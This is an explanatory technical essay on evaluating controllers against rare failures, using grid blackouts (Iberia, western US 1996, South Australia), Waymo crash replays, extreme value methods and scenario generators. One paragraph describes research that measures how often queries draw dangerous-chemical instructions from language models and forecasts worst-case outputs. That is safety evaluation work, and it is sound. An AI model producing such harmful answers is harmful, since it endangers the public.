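The panel concluded from its simulations that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia, the spinning mass that slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the European grid. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding on inertia, which matters because many commentators had blamed a lack of it. The panel also concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only fast automatic devices could have limited the voltage.

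Outsiders can only partly check these results. When NREL, a US national laboratory, attempted its own analysis, the operators had not released their measurements and the public recorders closest to the disturbance were offline, so it used frequency readings from across Europe and voltage readings from Portugal and Italy. The panel recommended that operators save a common model of the grid immediately after any major event, so that later simulations start from the same state.

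Albustami and Taha reproduced the mechanism on a test grid with 2,000 buses. Their method calculates the voltage at each relay, instead of on the transmission line, for the short period in which that relay could trip. It flagged every event that set off a second trip, and no plant it classified as safe then tripped. They compared the method with more detailed simulations, so the results support its arithmetic and the plausibility of the mechanism. The results can't establish why particular Spanish plants tripped, because the test grid doesn't represent Spain's grid.

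### Who disputes the causes

The panel found many causes and assigned no blame, and the companies have argued ever since about which cause matters most. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said it had assumed in its planning that every generator would meet its legal obligations. The final report partly supports this complaint, since it found that several large conventional generators delivered the required reactive power less than 75 percent of the time, though Spanish rules set no penalty for this.

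The large utilities blame Red Eléctrica. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that Marina Serrano, president of their association Aelec, accused the operator of running the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (conventional machines that spin in step with the grid) and of ignoring repeated warnings about voltage control. A technical review by a US research institute, EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), found that the number of scheduled plants able to control voltage was the lowest of 2025. Two of the utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review and supplied data for it, but the count of plants is easy to verify. Gouverneur's slides also confirm that Red Eléctrica decided on the morning of the blackout not to replace a unit in Andalusia that had dropped out.

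EPRI also doubts that the operators' response to the oscillations worked. It estimated that the damping ratio, which measures how quickly a swing dies away, was close to zero. That is weak evidence about the 0.63 Hz oscillation, because a swing that a faulty controller keeps driving will show almost no damping however stable the grid is. It is stronger evidence about the slower swing against eastern Europe. However, *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* concludes from recorded data that reconnecting the lines improved the damping of both oscillations but worsened the overvoltage.

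Red Eléctrica and the utilities could both be right. If a blackout needs two conditions together, removing either one prevents it. Full compliance by the generators might have stopped the cascade, and so might two more plants in the south. Rerunning the model with one change at a time would then show that each factor was decisive, but who had the duty to provide each one is a legal question that the reruns can't settle.

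Spain's regulator, the CNMC, is now deciding that. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that it expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and will leave Red Eléctrica's until last. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported on 3 December that the first fines, for minor infringements, were ready to be issued. Three cases involve alleged very serious infringements, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company. The CNMC is not neutral either. UKERC notes that Red Eléctrica had already asked for renewable plants to control voltage and was waiting for regulatory approval when the blackout happened.

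### The model that showed a stable grid in 1996

Step 5 of the procedure sometimes fails outright, and that can be the most useful result. On 10 August 1996 a power line in Oregon sagged into a tree, and over the next few minutes other lines and generators tripped. The grid of western North America then began to swing about once every four seconds. The swings grew until the grid broke into four pieces, and about 7.5 million customers lost power.

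When engineers put the same sequence of trips into the region's standard planning model, the simulated swings died away. Planners had used this model to decide how much power could safely flow from the north-west to California, so its error had affected everyday operation. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt describe the repair in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (1999). The standard model assumed that many turbine governors responded to frequency when in reality they did not. It also represented customers' electric motors too simply and left out important controls on the direct-current link to California. After engineers corrected these and other errors, the simulated swings grew as the real ones had.

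The planning model had been in use for years without anyone noticing a fault this large, because both the model and the grid are stable on an ordinary day. Only an event that brings the grid close to instability reveals that a model has too much damping. Several corrections went into the repaired model together, so a good match to one blackout supports each correction much less than it supports the whole set. The western grid's reliability council later required owners to test their generators and submit measured data, which checks the parts of the model separately.

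### The hidden counter in South Australia

On 28 September 2016, tornadoes brought down three transmission lines in South Australia and caused six voltage dips within about two minutes. The state's wind farms rode through the early dips, as their licences required. Then nine of them cut their output by a total of 456 MW in less than seven seconds. Imports from neighbouring Victoria rose to make up the difference and overloaded the interconnector, which tripped, and the whole state lost power.

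The cause was a setting in the turbines' control software that made a turbine stop or reduce output to protect itself if it had ridden through more than a preset number of dips in the previous two minutes. AEMO, the Australian market operator, said in its final report, *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), that it had not known of this setting, which was missing from the owners' models.

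A test with a single voltage dip, however deep, could not have revealed the counter. The scenario $x$ has to include a rapid sequence of dips, and before the storm nobody outside the manufacturers had a reason to write such a scenario. Once AEMO knew about the counter, it could model the event without it, and the results indicated that South Australia would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had kept running. The wind farms' owners changed the settings soon after the blackout.

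### Casting Waymo's software in fatal crashes

AEMO's rerun is an example of counterfactual replay, which means rerunning a reconstructed event with a different controller or setting. Waymo applied this method to driving in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021). Scanlon and colleagues reconstructed 72 of the fatal crashes that happened between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was running its driverless service at the time of the study. They then replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software.

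Scanlon and colleagues distinguished the initiator, the road user whose action started the conflict (for instance, by running a red light), from the responder, the other party. They tested the software in both roles where the crash allowed it, which gave 91 simulations.

| Role of Waymo's software | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
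| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

The perfect score as initiator was relatively easy to achieve, because many of the human initiators were speeding, drunk or ignoring a signal. Software that obeys the speed limit and stops at red lights will avoid their crashes almost by definition. The score shows that the software does not repeat those errors. The responder role is a harder test, because the software cannot prevent the danger from arising. If the 39 responder cases are treated as a random sample, 32 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about two-thirds to nine-tenths.

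Like any replay of a log, the simulations keep the other road user on the original path. That is reasonable for a driver who ran a red light without looking, but pessimistic for an attentive one. A fixed path can also make the software look safer than it is. If the simulated car approaches a junction more slowly than the human did, it may arrive a second later, after the other car has passed. The replay counts this as an avoided crash, even though in another run of the same traffic a slower car might hit a different vehicle that a faster one would have missed. Evaluators should credit slower driving for shorter stopping distances and gentler impacts, but not for lucky timing. They can separate these effects by repeating the run with the other car arriving a second or two earlier or later.

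### What replay leaves out

Past crashes are a biased set of tests, because each is in the set only because a human failed. Write $F_h$ for the scenarios in which a human driver crashes and $F_c$ for those in which the new controller does. The controller's failure probability then has two parts:

$$P(F_c) = P(F_c \mid F_h)\,P(F_h) + P(F_c \text{ and not } F_h)$$

Replays like Waymo's estimate $P(F_c \mid F_h)$, the share of human crashes that the controller would not have avoided. They do not measure the last term, which covers situations that people handle easily and the controller does not. If a replay shows that a controller would repeat only one human crash in ten, the controller is ten times safer than people if the last term is zero, but more dangerous than people if it causes new crashes at more than nine-tenths of the human rate. Reconstructing human crashes in Chandler could not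 have predicted that robotaxis would stall during the San Francisco power cut, because human drivers do not wait for remote staff to answer.

Hindsight also distorts reconstructions, because investigators who know the outcome look for whatever pointed towards it. Renewable output on 28 April followed the pattern of an ordinary spring day, and Spanish wind and solar plants had been running at a fixed power factor for years. These conditions contributed to the blackout, but a controller that raised an alarm whenever they occurred would have done so all spring. To find out whether a warning sign is useful, an evaluator also has to look for it on days without a blackout. The low number of plants controlling voltage stands out by that test, since EPRI found no lower number in 2025.

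There are also very few events to learn from. The Iberian blackout was the first overvoltage cascade to bring down part of the continental European grid, so there is no second case for testing a model fitted to it. Several models may fit the event equally well but predict different outcomes for the next one. In Iberia, either real demand or rooftop solar could explain the missing megawatts. Both explanations leave nearly the same trace in the transmission record, but they require different repairs. Evaluators should therefore keep every reconstruction that fits and test the new controller in all of them.

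### Learning from a single failure

In *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025) developed CalNF, a method that does something like this automatically. It learns a distribution over the hidden conditions behind a failure instead of one best guess. In the notation above, it approximates $p(x \mid y)$ when the log $y$ covers thousands of normal moments and very few failing ones.

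The basic tool is a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple bell curve into a complicated distribution. It is flexible enough to memorise a small data set. Dawson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if one of $N$ failure examples moves by a distance $d$, the best-fitting distribution moves by $d/N$. This shift is negligible with thousands of examples, but with only one, the distribution moves by the full amount of any noise in that example. The usual remedy is a penalty that keeps the failure distribution close to the distribution for normal operation. A penalty that is too weak still lets the network memorise noise, while one that is too strong makes the failure look like normal operation. With so little data, nobody can tell in advance which strength is right.

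CalNF gets around this in three steps:

1. It draws several random subsets of the failure data, five in the experiments, with repeats allowed.
2. It trains one network on all the subsets and on the normal data together. A label $c$ tells the network which distribution to produce: all zeros for normal operation, and a single 1 in a different position for each subset. A penalty discourages the subsets' distributions from drifting apart, since they all describe the same failure.
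3. It searches for the label $c^*$ that best explains the complete failure data.

The network can therefore represent the failure only as a blend of patterns learned from all the data, with a few numbers left to adjust. Dawson and colleagues also prove that the distance between the normal and failure distributions is at most $L\lVert c^*\rVert$, where $L$ limits how sharply the network's output can change with the label.

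One experiment used a small drone whose control surfaces had been disabled in flight. The network learned from ten normal flights and 58 data points from one failed flight, then had to predict a different failed flight. On a score where higher is better, CalNF reached 7.55, an ensemble of separately trained flows 6.65, and the best version with the usual penalty 3.26. The lead over the ensemble is within the variation between training runs. The paper states that CalNF beat the alternatives on every problem, but in its own results the ensemble scored slightly higher on a two-dimensional toy example (−0.84 against −0.90). One of the simpler methods with a penalty was also slightly better at detecting new drone failures, on both measures used.

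The larger case study concerns Southwest Airlines, which cancelled more than 16,000 flights in December 2022. Dawson and colleagues built a queueing model of the airline's busiest airports. Its hidden conditions included ground delays and the number of aircraft that started each day at each airport, which the airline does not publish. In the four-airport model, ground delays rose at Denver, Chicago Midway and Dallas, which had severe cold, but not at Las Vegas, which had none.

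A queueing model of ten airports suggested how the disruption spread. It inferred a growing shortage of aircraft at Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix over the second, third and fourth days of the crisis. Nearly half the aircraft bound for Las Vegas or Phoenix pass through Denver or Midway first, so a storm in Denver could leave passengers in Las Vegas without a plane. This explanation fits the flight records, but nobody outside the airline can compare the inferred shortages with the real ones. The model also allowed for aircraft shortages from the start but did not include crews, so if crew scheduling was the main fault, as the pilots' union argued, the model could not have identified it.

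An evaluator can use the learned distribution to generate hundreds of new conditions similar to those of the failure, and test a proposed controller on them instead of on a single replay. Dawson and colleagues suggest this use but had not yet tried it. They warn that the method may not help when a failure has little in common with normal operation, because the network then gains nothing from the normal data. The method also doesn't estimate how probable the failure was.

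## Extrapolating from near misses and smaller failures

Reconstructed disasters are too few to show how often such events happen, but milder events are much more common. An evaluator can measure how quickly these become rarer as they get more severe, then extend the trend to disasters. This method relies on extreme value theory. According to Åsljung's *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2022), the theory was first used by civil engineers, who needed to know, for example, how often the sea would rise above a wall of a given height, even if it had never done so in the records.

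### From a threshold to a probability

The usual version of the method has four steps.

1. Choose a severity measure, a number that rises as a situation gets closer to disaster and has a known value $z$ at the point of disaster. For cars it could be the time left before a collision, with the sign reversed so that larger means worse.
2. Choose a high threshold $u$ and keep only the events above it, the exceedances.
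3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which those events exceed $u$.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate the probability of reaching $z$:

$$P(Z > z) \approx \zeta_u \left(1 + k\,\frac{z-u}{s}\right)^{-1/k}$$

Here $Z$ is the severity of a randomly chosen event, and $\zeta_u$ is the share of events that exceed the threshold $u$. The scale $s$ sets how far above $u$ a typical exceedance reaches. When the shape $k$ is zero, the formula becomes $\zeta_u e^{-(z-u)/s}$, so the probability of exceeding $z$ falls by a factor of about 2.7 each time $z$ rises by $s$. When $k$ is positive, the tail is heavier and extreme events are more common. When $k$ is negative, no event can be more severe than $u + s/|k|$.

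Evaluators use the generalised Pareto distribution because a theorem shows that, for a very wide range of random quantities, the excesses over a high enough threshold approach it, much as averages approach a bell curve. Evaluators therefore don't need to know how ordinary events are distributed. They still have to choose the threshold $u$, because the theorem doesn't give a value for it. If $u$ is too low, ordinary events distort the fit, and if it is too high, too few events remain. Åsljung describes the usual compromise of taking the lowest threshold above which the fitted shape stays steady, but admits that finding it often relies on experience.

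### Small errors in the shape

Suppose 1 percent of events exceed $u$ and disaster lies eight scale units above it. The answer then depends almost entirely on $k$.

| Shape $k$ | Where the tail ends | Estimated probability of disaster per event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | nowhere | 84 in a million |
| 0 | nowhere | 3.4 in a million |
| −0.1 | 10 scale units above $u$ | 1 in a billion |
| −0.125 | 8 scale units above $u$ | 0 |

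These shapes are hard to tell apart in practice. With $n$ exceedances, the standard error of the fitted shape is about $(1+k)/\sqrt{n}$. Ten thousand recorded events would give 100 exceedances and a standard error of about 0.1, so if the best fit is zero, every row of the table lies within the 95 percent range. With a million events, a hundred times as much data, the range narrows to between −0.02 and 0.02. The estimate still varies from 1.6 to 6 in a million, but that is precise enough to be useful.

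### Predicting crashes from near misses

In *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, Songchitruksa and Tarko tested the method against records of right-angle collisions at traffic lights in Indiana. They filmed each intersection for eight hours and measured the post-encroachment time, the gap between one vehicle leaving a spot and a vehicle from the crossing road reaching it. A gap of zero means a collision. They measured the gaps by hand, frame by frame, because the automatic video systems they tried were too inaccurate. They call the relationship between their estimates and the recorded crash counts promising, but the estimates were very uncertain. A simulation suggested that a few weeks of observation would be as precise as three years of crash counts.

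Eight hours of footage from one of their intersections left the collision rate very uncertain. They kept the two shortest gaps from each quarter of an hour, 62 in all, and fitted a related distribution with the same shape parameter. Their simplest model gave a shape of −0.237 with a standard error of 0.061. The fitted curve implies about one collision in 35,000 quarter-hours, or one every two years if traffic runs for 12 hours a day. Raising the shape by one standard error, with the other parameters fixed, gives 27 collisions a year. Lowering it by the same amount makes a collision impossible. This comparison exaggerates the uncertainty, because a new fit with a different shape would also change the other parameters, but it explains why they asked for weeks of data.

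Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, had much more data, from a field test in which people drove 250,000 km. They estimated the rate of rear-end collisions from near misses and found it reasonable compared with crash statistics. However, Åsljung's thesis explains that two ways of fitting the curve gave somewhat different results, and that fitting only a few of the most extreme events made the drivers look significantly better than average. The researchers attributed this to the drivers' test-driver training. That is plausible, but nobody had an independent crash rate for those drivers, so the comparison with crash statistics could not show which fit was right.

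*Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (Åsljung and Fredriksson) shows with field data that the result also depends on the severity measure. Time to collision, the obvious choice, treats some very different situations as equal. A car closing at 10 metres a second on an obstacle 20 metres ahead has two seconds left, and so does a car closing at 20 metres a second from 40 metres. The slower car has to brake at 2.5 m/s² to stop in time and the faster one at 5 m/s². If the brakes can manage 8 m/s², the slower car needs 31 percent of their capacity and the faster one 63 percent. This ratio is the brake threat number, and when it exceeds 1, braking can no longer prevent the crash. Åsljung found that measures tied to the point where a crash becomes unavoidable gave more credible collision rates than time to collision. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems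 via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio with field data from Volvo cars to estimate the mean time between failures.

Near misses can also be simulated, so researchers can study a road or a controller that doesn't exist yet. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) simulated an hour of traffic at five intersections in Leeds, five times each, and compared the crash predictions from simulated near misses with police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023. The simulated drivers followed a standard set of hand-written rules in one version and a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries in the other. Near misses between the model-driven vehicles gave predictions in line with the crash record, while those between the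 rule-following drivers gave no meaningful prediction, presumably because nobody had calibrated the rules to those intersections.

The learned drivers also crashed in the simulation, but counting those crashes was a poor way to predict real ones. Liu and colleagues had expected this, because the training data contain many near misses but hardly any crashes. Their result is a good argument for extrapolating from near misses instead of trusting simulated crashes. Still, three years of crash records from one intersection are a weak test. If police recorded six crashes in that time, the true rate could be from 0.7 to 4.4 a year, and a prediction could be wrong by a factor of two and still agree with the record.

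Researchers have also begun to use driverless cars to observe traffic. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies extreme value models to Waymo's sensor data, treating the closest approach of each pair of vehicles as one observation. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review, describes similar work by Anis and colleagues on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. These studies estimate the crash risk on particular roads, not the failure rate of Waymo's software. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed the known ways of reducing the road testing needed to approve a controller, including extreme value analysis. They concluded that all have substantial gaps and that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

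### How blackout sizes are distributed

The milder events on a grid are smaller blackouts, and engineers measure their size by the power lost, the energy not delivered or the number of customers cut off. Many studies have found that large blackouts follow a power law:

$$P(S > x) = \left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $S$ is the size of a blackout, and $x_{\min}$ is the size above which the law holds. Far out in the tail, the law is a generalised Pareto distribution with shape $k = 1/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1, a blackout ten times as large is only ten times as rare. For blackouts, $k$ is typically close to 1, which gives a far heavier tail than any shape in the table above.

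Carreras, Dobson, Newman and colleagues found this pattern in North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998. Hines, Apt and Talukdar later extended the data to 2006, again found strong support for a power law, and saw no decline in the frequency of large blackouts. Published exponents are not always directly comparable because some papers give the exponent of the probability density, which is $\alpha + 1$. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) lists density exponents of 1.3 to 2.0 ($\alpha$ of 0.3 to 1.0) for undelivered energy in the early North American data, about 1.6 ($\alpha$ of 0.6) for New Zealand and 1.8 ($\alpha$ of 0.8) for China. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* finds an $\alpha$ of 1 for power lost in North America. For customers affected in the United States, *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics*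 (2018) cites estimates of 0.8 to 1.3.

These differences matter because the average size of a blackout, $\alpha x_{\min}/(\alpha-1)$, exists only if $\alpha$ is above 1. The next table shows what each exponent from the last two papers would mean for losses.

| Data | $\alpha$ | Average size, as a multiple of $x_{\min}$ | Share of all losses due to the largest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US outages, off-peak winter months | 1.74 | 2.4 | 14% |
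| US outages, whole year | 1.30 | 4.3 | 35% |
| US outages, peak summer months | 1.22 | 5.5 | 44% |
| North America, power lost | 1.00 | infinite | not defined |

A blackout can't be larger than the grid, so the real average is finite. But when $\alpha$ is 1, the average depends on where the evaluator sets the upper limit. If the largest possible blackout is 1,000 times $x_{\min}$, the average is about 6.9 times $x_{\min}$. Raising the limit tenfold increases the average to about 9.2 times $x_{\min}$.

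Even when the average exists, a historical record estimates it poorly. Halving the error in an average takes four times as much data for ordinary quantities, but about 20 times as much when $\alpha$ is 1.3. Most short records contain no giant blackout, so their average is too low until a single event pushes it far up. Comparing two grid controllers by their average annual losses therefore mostly measures which one happened to be in charge during the worst event.

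Researchers disagree about why blackout sizes follow a power law. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) argues that they inherit it from city sizes, because a large blackout usually cuts off a large city. The paper also reports that methods that focus on the tail clearly indicate a finite average, while a naive fit to all the data would suggest an infinite one. If city sizes fully explained the power law, a better controller could make blackouts rarer but could hardly change $\alpha$. But city sizes don't change with the seasons, so they can't explain why $\alpha$ is 1.22 in summer and 1.74 in winter. The 2018 paper attributes that difference to the load on the grid. If so, a controller that keeps lines further from their limits might also change $\alpha$.

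Having many smaller outages to study also helps less than one might expect. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) found that the power law covered only 15 percent of events when size was measured by undelivered energy, and less than 10 percent when it was measured by power lost. The tail for power lost contained 57 events. With that many events and an $\alpha$ of about 1.1, the 95 percent range for $\alpha$ is roughly 0.8 to 1.4, which is too wide to show whether the average is finite.

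### When a disaster is not a larger near miss

Extrapolating this way assumes that disasters come from the same process as milder events. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states this as a requirement that the process behave smoothly enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. The assumption is reasonable for a driver who follows too closely, because the near misses and the crash differ only in how hard the car in front brakes. It usually brakes gently, sometimes brakes hard, and very rarely brakes too hard for the driver to stop in time.

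Some near misses don't belong to that process. Songchitruksa and Tarko recorded many short gaps when queues backed up into an intersection and cars crept past each other at walking pace. Treating those gaps as equal to a car running a red light would overstate the danger, but leaving them out would make a congested intersection look safe. Songchitruksa and Tarko filtered out the slowest crossings at the worst-affected sites, and said there was no definite rule for how much to filter.

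The opposite error, underestimating the risk, is more dangerous because some disasters have no near misses in the data. The overvoltage relays in Spain, the dip counter in South Australia's wind turbines and the queue for Waymo's remote staff each had a threshold below which nothing went wrong, so a smooth curve fitted to the milder events would not have predicted the sudden failure above it. Extrapolation accounts only for the kinds of failure that produce near misses. If those have a combined probability of one in a billion and a hidden threshold adds one in a million, the estimate is about a thousand times too low, however well the curve fits the data.

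With learned controllers, near misses can also go unrecorded. A car usually calculates its brake threat number from what its own sensors detect, so if the software fails to see a pedestrian who then steps out of the way, the log contains no near miss. Åsljung notes that checking for missed objects would require a dependable reference sensor. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, doubt that the mathematical assumptions behind such extrapolation hold in most practical cases, even before accounting for errors in fitting the parameters. The assumption of independent events looks doubtful for grids as well, since the waiting times between North American blackouts do not follow the exponential pattern that independent events would produce.

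Extrapolating from near misses assumes that disasters have the same causes and follow the same statistical pattern as smaller events. Evaluators can partly test this assumption. They can sort near misses by cause, fit each group separately, and check whether past disasters had the same causes. They can also hide the most severe tenth of the data and try to predict it from the rest. This will expose a badly fitted curve, but not a threshold beyond the recorded data at which the pattern changes.

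Near misses are more reliable for comparing releases of the same software than for estimating absolute risk, because many of the errors in the absolute estimate affect both releases alike. Åsljung proposes using near misses to monitor a fleet after launch. In a simulated field test, this monitor stopped unsafe software much sooner than counting collisions would have.

### Checking forecasts against larger samples

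Evaluators of cars and grids can rarely collect enough disasters to check a forecast, but researchers can check forecasts for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they can generate queries by the thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability $p$ that each query would draw out a harmful answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They converted it to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each score, using only the ten highest scores from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries. Fitting a straight line amounts to setting the shape $k$ to zero on the new scale, so theory supplies the value of the parameter that is hardest to estimate. They then forecast the most dangerous query among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within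 a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72 percent of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly uses extreme value theory to forecast the worst risk among queries nobody has tried yet. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, so their error rates do not cover people who change their approach after a refusal.

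## Generating extreme scenarios

A curve fitted to near misses gives a rate of disasters, but no disaster that an evaluator can run a controller through. For that, the evaluator needs a generator, a program that produces complete scenarios, including some more extreme than anything in the operating record. The obvious way to build one is to fit it to the record, but then it inherits the record's gaps. Ding, Xu and colleagues, in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, give the usual training rule. The generator is a probability distribution $p_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and training looks for the parameters that make the $N$ recorded scenarios as probable as possible:

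$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i)$$

A failure that never happened adds nothing to this sum. The fitted generator still gives it some probability, but that probability comes from the formula chosen for $p_\theta$. Two generators that fit the record equally well can give the same failure probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand.

Hand-written traffic rules can leave the same gap. In *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021) ran a simple driving program for about 1.2 million miles in each of two traffic simulators. The first, SUMO, produced no accidents, because its designers built it for accident-free traffic. The researchers' own model, built from data on how people drive, produced 276. From the SUMO runs alone, the zero-failure bound would give an accident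 rate of at most 2.5 per million miles, while the rate in the other model was 230. Neither estimate is necessarily right, but the difference clearly came from the assumptions about the other drivers.

Operating records contain few catastrophic events, so generating extreme scenarios requires information from outside them. That information can come from a model of human error, a network trained on broader data, the laws of physics, or expert judgement.

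### Drivers who overlook a neighbour

In a traffic model from the University of Michigan, crashes happen because simulated drivers sometimes fail to notice another car. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, start with ordinary driving. From recorded traffic they estimate $P(u \mid s)$, the probability that drivers take the actions $u$, such as braking or changing lanes, in the situation $s$. The natural probability of a whole scenario is then a product over its time steps:

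$$p(x) = P(s_0)\prod_{k=0}^{T} P(u_k \mid s_k)$$

This assumes that the next action depends only on the current situation, so a driver who has been stuck behind a slow car for two minutes behaves the same as one who has just caught up to it.

Simulated drivers modelled on ordinary traffic may crash less often than real ones, so the researchers add lapses. At every time step, each simulated driver has some probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The driver may then cut in on that vehicle or turn left across its path. Whether they crash depends on the traffic during the lapse, not on a script.

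The researchers then tune the lapses to police data. Let $R_k$ be the real frequency of crash type $k$, such as rear-end collisions, and let $A_{k,i}$ be the frequency of that type due to error $i$ at its starting rate. If the researchers multiply the rate of error $i$ by a factor $I_i$, the simulated frequency should become

$$\hat R_k = \sum_i A_{k,i}\, I_i$$

An optimiser chooses factors between 0.5 and 2 that minimise the sum of the differences $|\hat R_k - R_k|$. The equation assumes that doubling an error's rate doubles the crashes it causes. This holds only for small changes, so the researchers rerun the simulation with the new rates and repeat the adjustment until the mix of crashes settles.

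*Part II* (2026) applies the model to a virtual copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types and road layouts also resembled Ann Arbor's. Because every scenario in the model has a natural probability $p(x)$, researchers can use importance sampling to estimate failure probabilities.

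### Does matching the crash record validate the model?

The agreement between the total crash rates, 2.93 and 3.00, is mostly evidence that the tuning worked, though Liu, Wang and colleagues say it confirms the model's fidelity. The tuning targeted the frequencies of the crash types, which add up to the total crash rate, so a model with the wrong causes could match just as well.

Suppose half of all sideswipes happen because a driver overlooks a car in the blind spot, and half because a driver overlooks a car that is already changing lanes. A model that halves the rate of the first lapse and raises the rate of the second by half predicts the same number of sideswipes, so both mixtures fit the crash record equally well unless the two lapses affect some other crash type differently. But a driverless car that never lingers in blind spots would avoid most crashes of the first kind and few of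 the second, so two models that predict the same crash rate for human drivers can predict different rates for the controller under test.

The tuned error rates also don't measure how often people stop paying attention. Each round can at most halve or double a rate, so ten rounds could change it about a thousandfold. The researchers cite a breakdown of crash causes in which failures of recognition account for about 41 percent, bad decisions for 33 percent, poor execution for 11 percent and sleep for 7 percent. Overlooking a neighbouring vehicle resembles a failure of recognition. If real drivers cause some crashes by seeing a car and misjudging its speed, the tuning will replace those crashes with ones caused by extra inattention.

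The target crash rate is statewide, but the simulated roads are those of a test track. The rate also comes from police reports, while a simulator counts contacts that nobody would report. In the county around Ann Arbor, collisions between vehicles and crashes involving pedestrians together made up 63.3 percent of reported crashes in 2021. Overlooking a nearby road user can't cause most of the rest, such as a car sliding off an icy road. If the target rate of 3.00 includes those crashes, the simulated drivers must hit each other too often to reach it.

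Independent validation would use data that played no part in the tuning. The researchers had no real measurements of traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation. They could still leave one crash type out of the tuning and try to predict it, or tune the model to Ann Arbor and test it on another city. Near misses would be especially useful because they are common enough to measure within weeks. So far, the close match shows that the calibration succeeded, but the model's predictions for driverless cars remain largely unvalidated.

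### Networks that learn to generate scenes

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an artificial scenario $G(z)$, and the discriminator estimates whether a scenario is real or artificial. The two train against each other until the artificial scenarios are hard to distinguish from real ones. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) explains that GANs concentrate on typical cases and represent extremes poorly.

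Generative networks can miss extreme events partly because their random input $z$ usually follows a bell curve. If the generator can stretch distances by at most a factor $L$, an output at distance $r$ from the typical one requires a $z$ at least $r/L$ from the centre. On a bell curve, a value more than 10 standard deviations out is about $4 \times 10^{16}$ times less probable than one more than 5 out. The power-law tail of blackout sizes falls far more slowly, so such a network can't reproduce it however long it trains. One remedy is to draw $z$ from a heavy-tailed distribution, and another is to condition the generator on a fitted generalised Pareto curve. Both require someone to choose or estimate how heavy the tail is, which is uncertain.

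Diffusion models learn to remove noise. During training, a program adds a little random noise to a real example over many steps until only noise is left, and the network learns to predict the noise added at each step. To generate a new example, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. Gu and colleagues describe this training as stable and the results as detailed, but generation is slow.

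Users can steer a diffusion model towards dangerous scenarios. The resulting crashes may be plausible, but their frequency depends on the chosen settings and no longer matches how often they occur naturally. *RADE* (2025) describes a traffic generator with an adjustable risk level. Raising the risk level and the traffic volume together increased the average crash rate from 7.3 percent to 88.9 percent.

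A driving world model generates what the car's sensors would record next, given what they have recorded so far and how the car moves. This allows closed-loop tests of the whole system, including the software that recognises objects. *The Waymo World Model* (February 2026) describes a model built on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road and the other traffic, or describe a scene in words. The published examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and an elephant.

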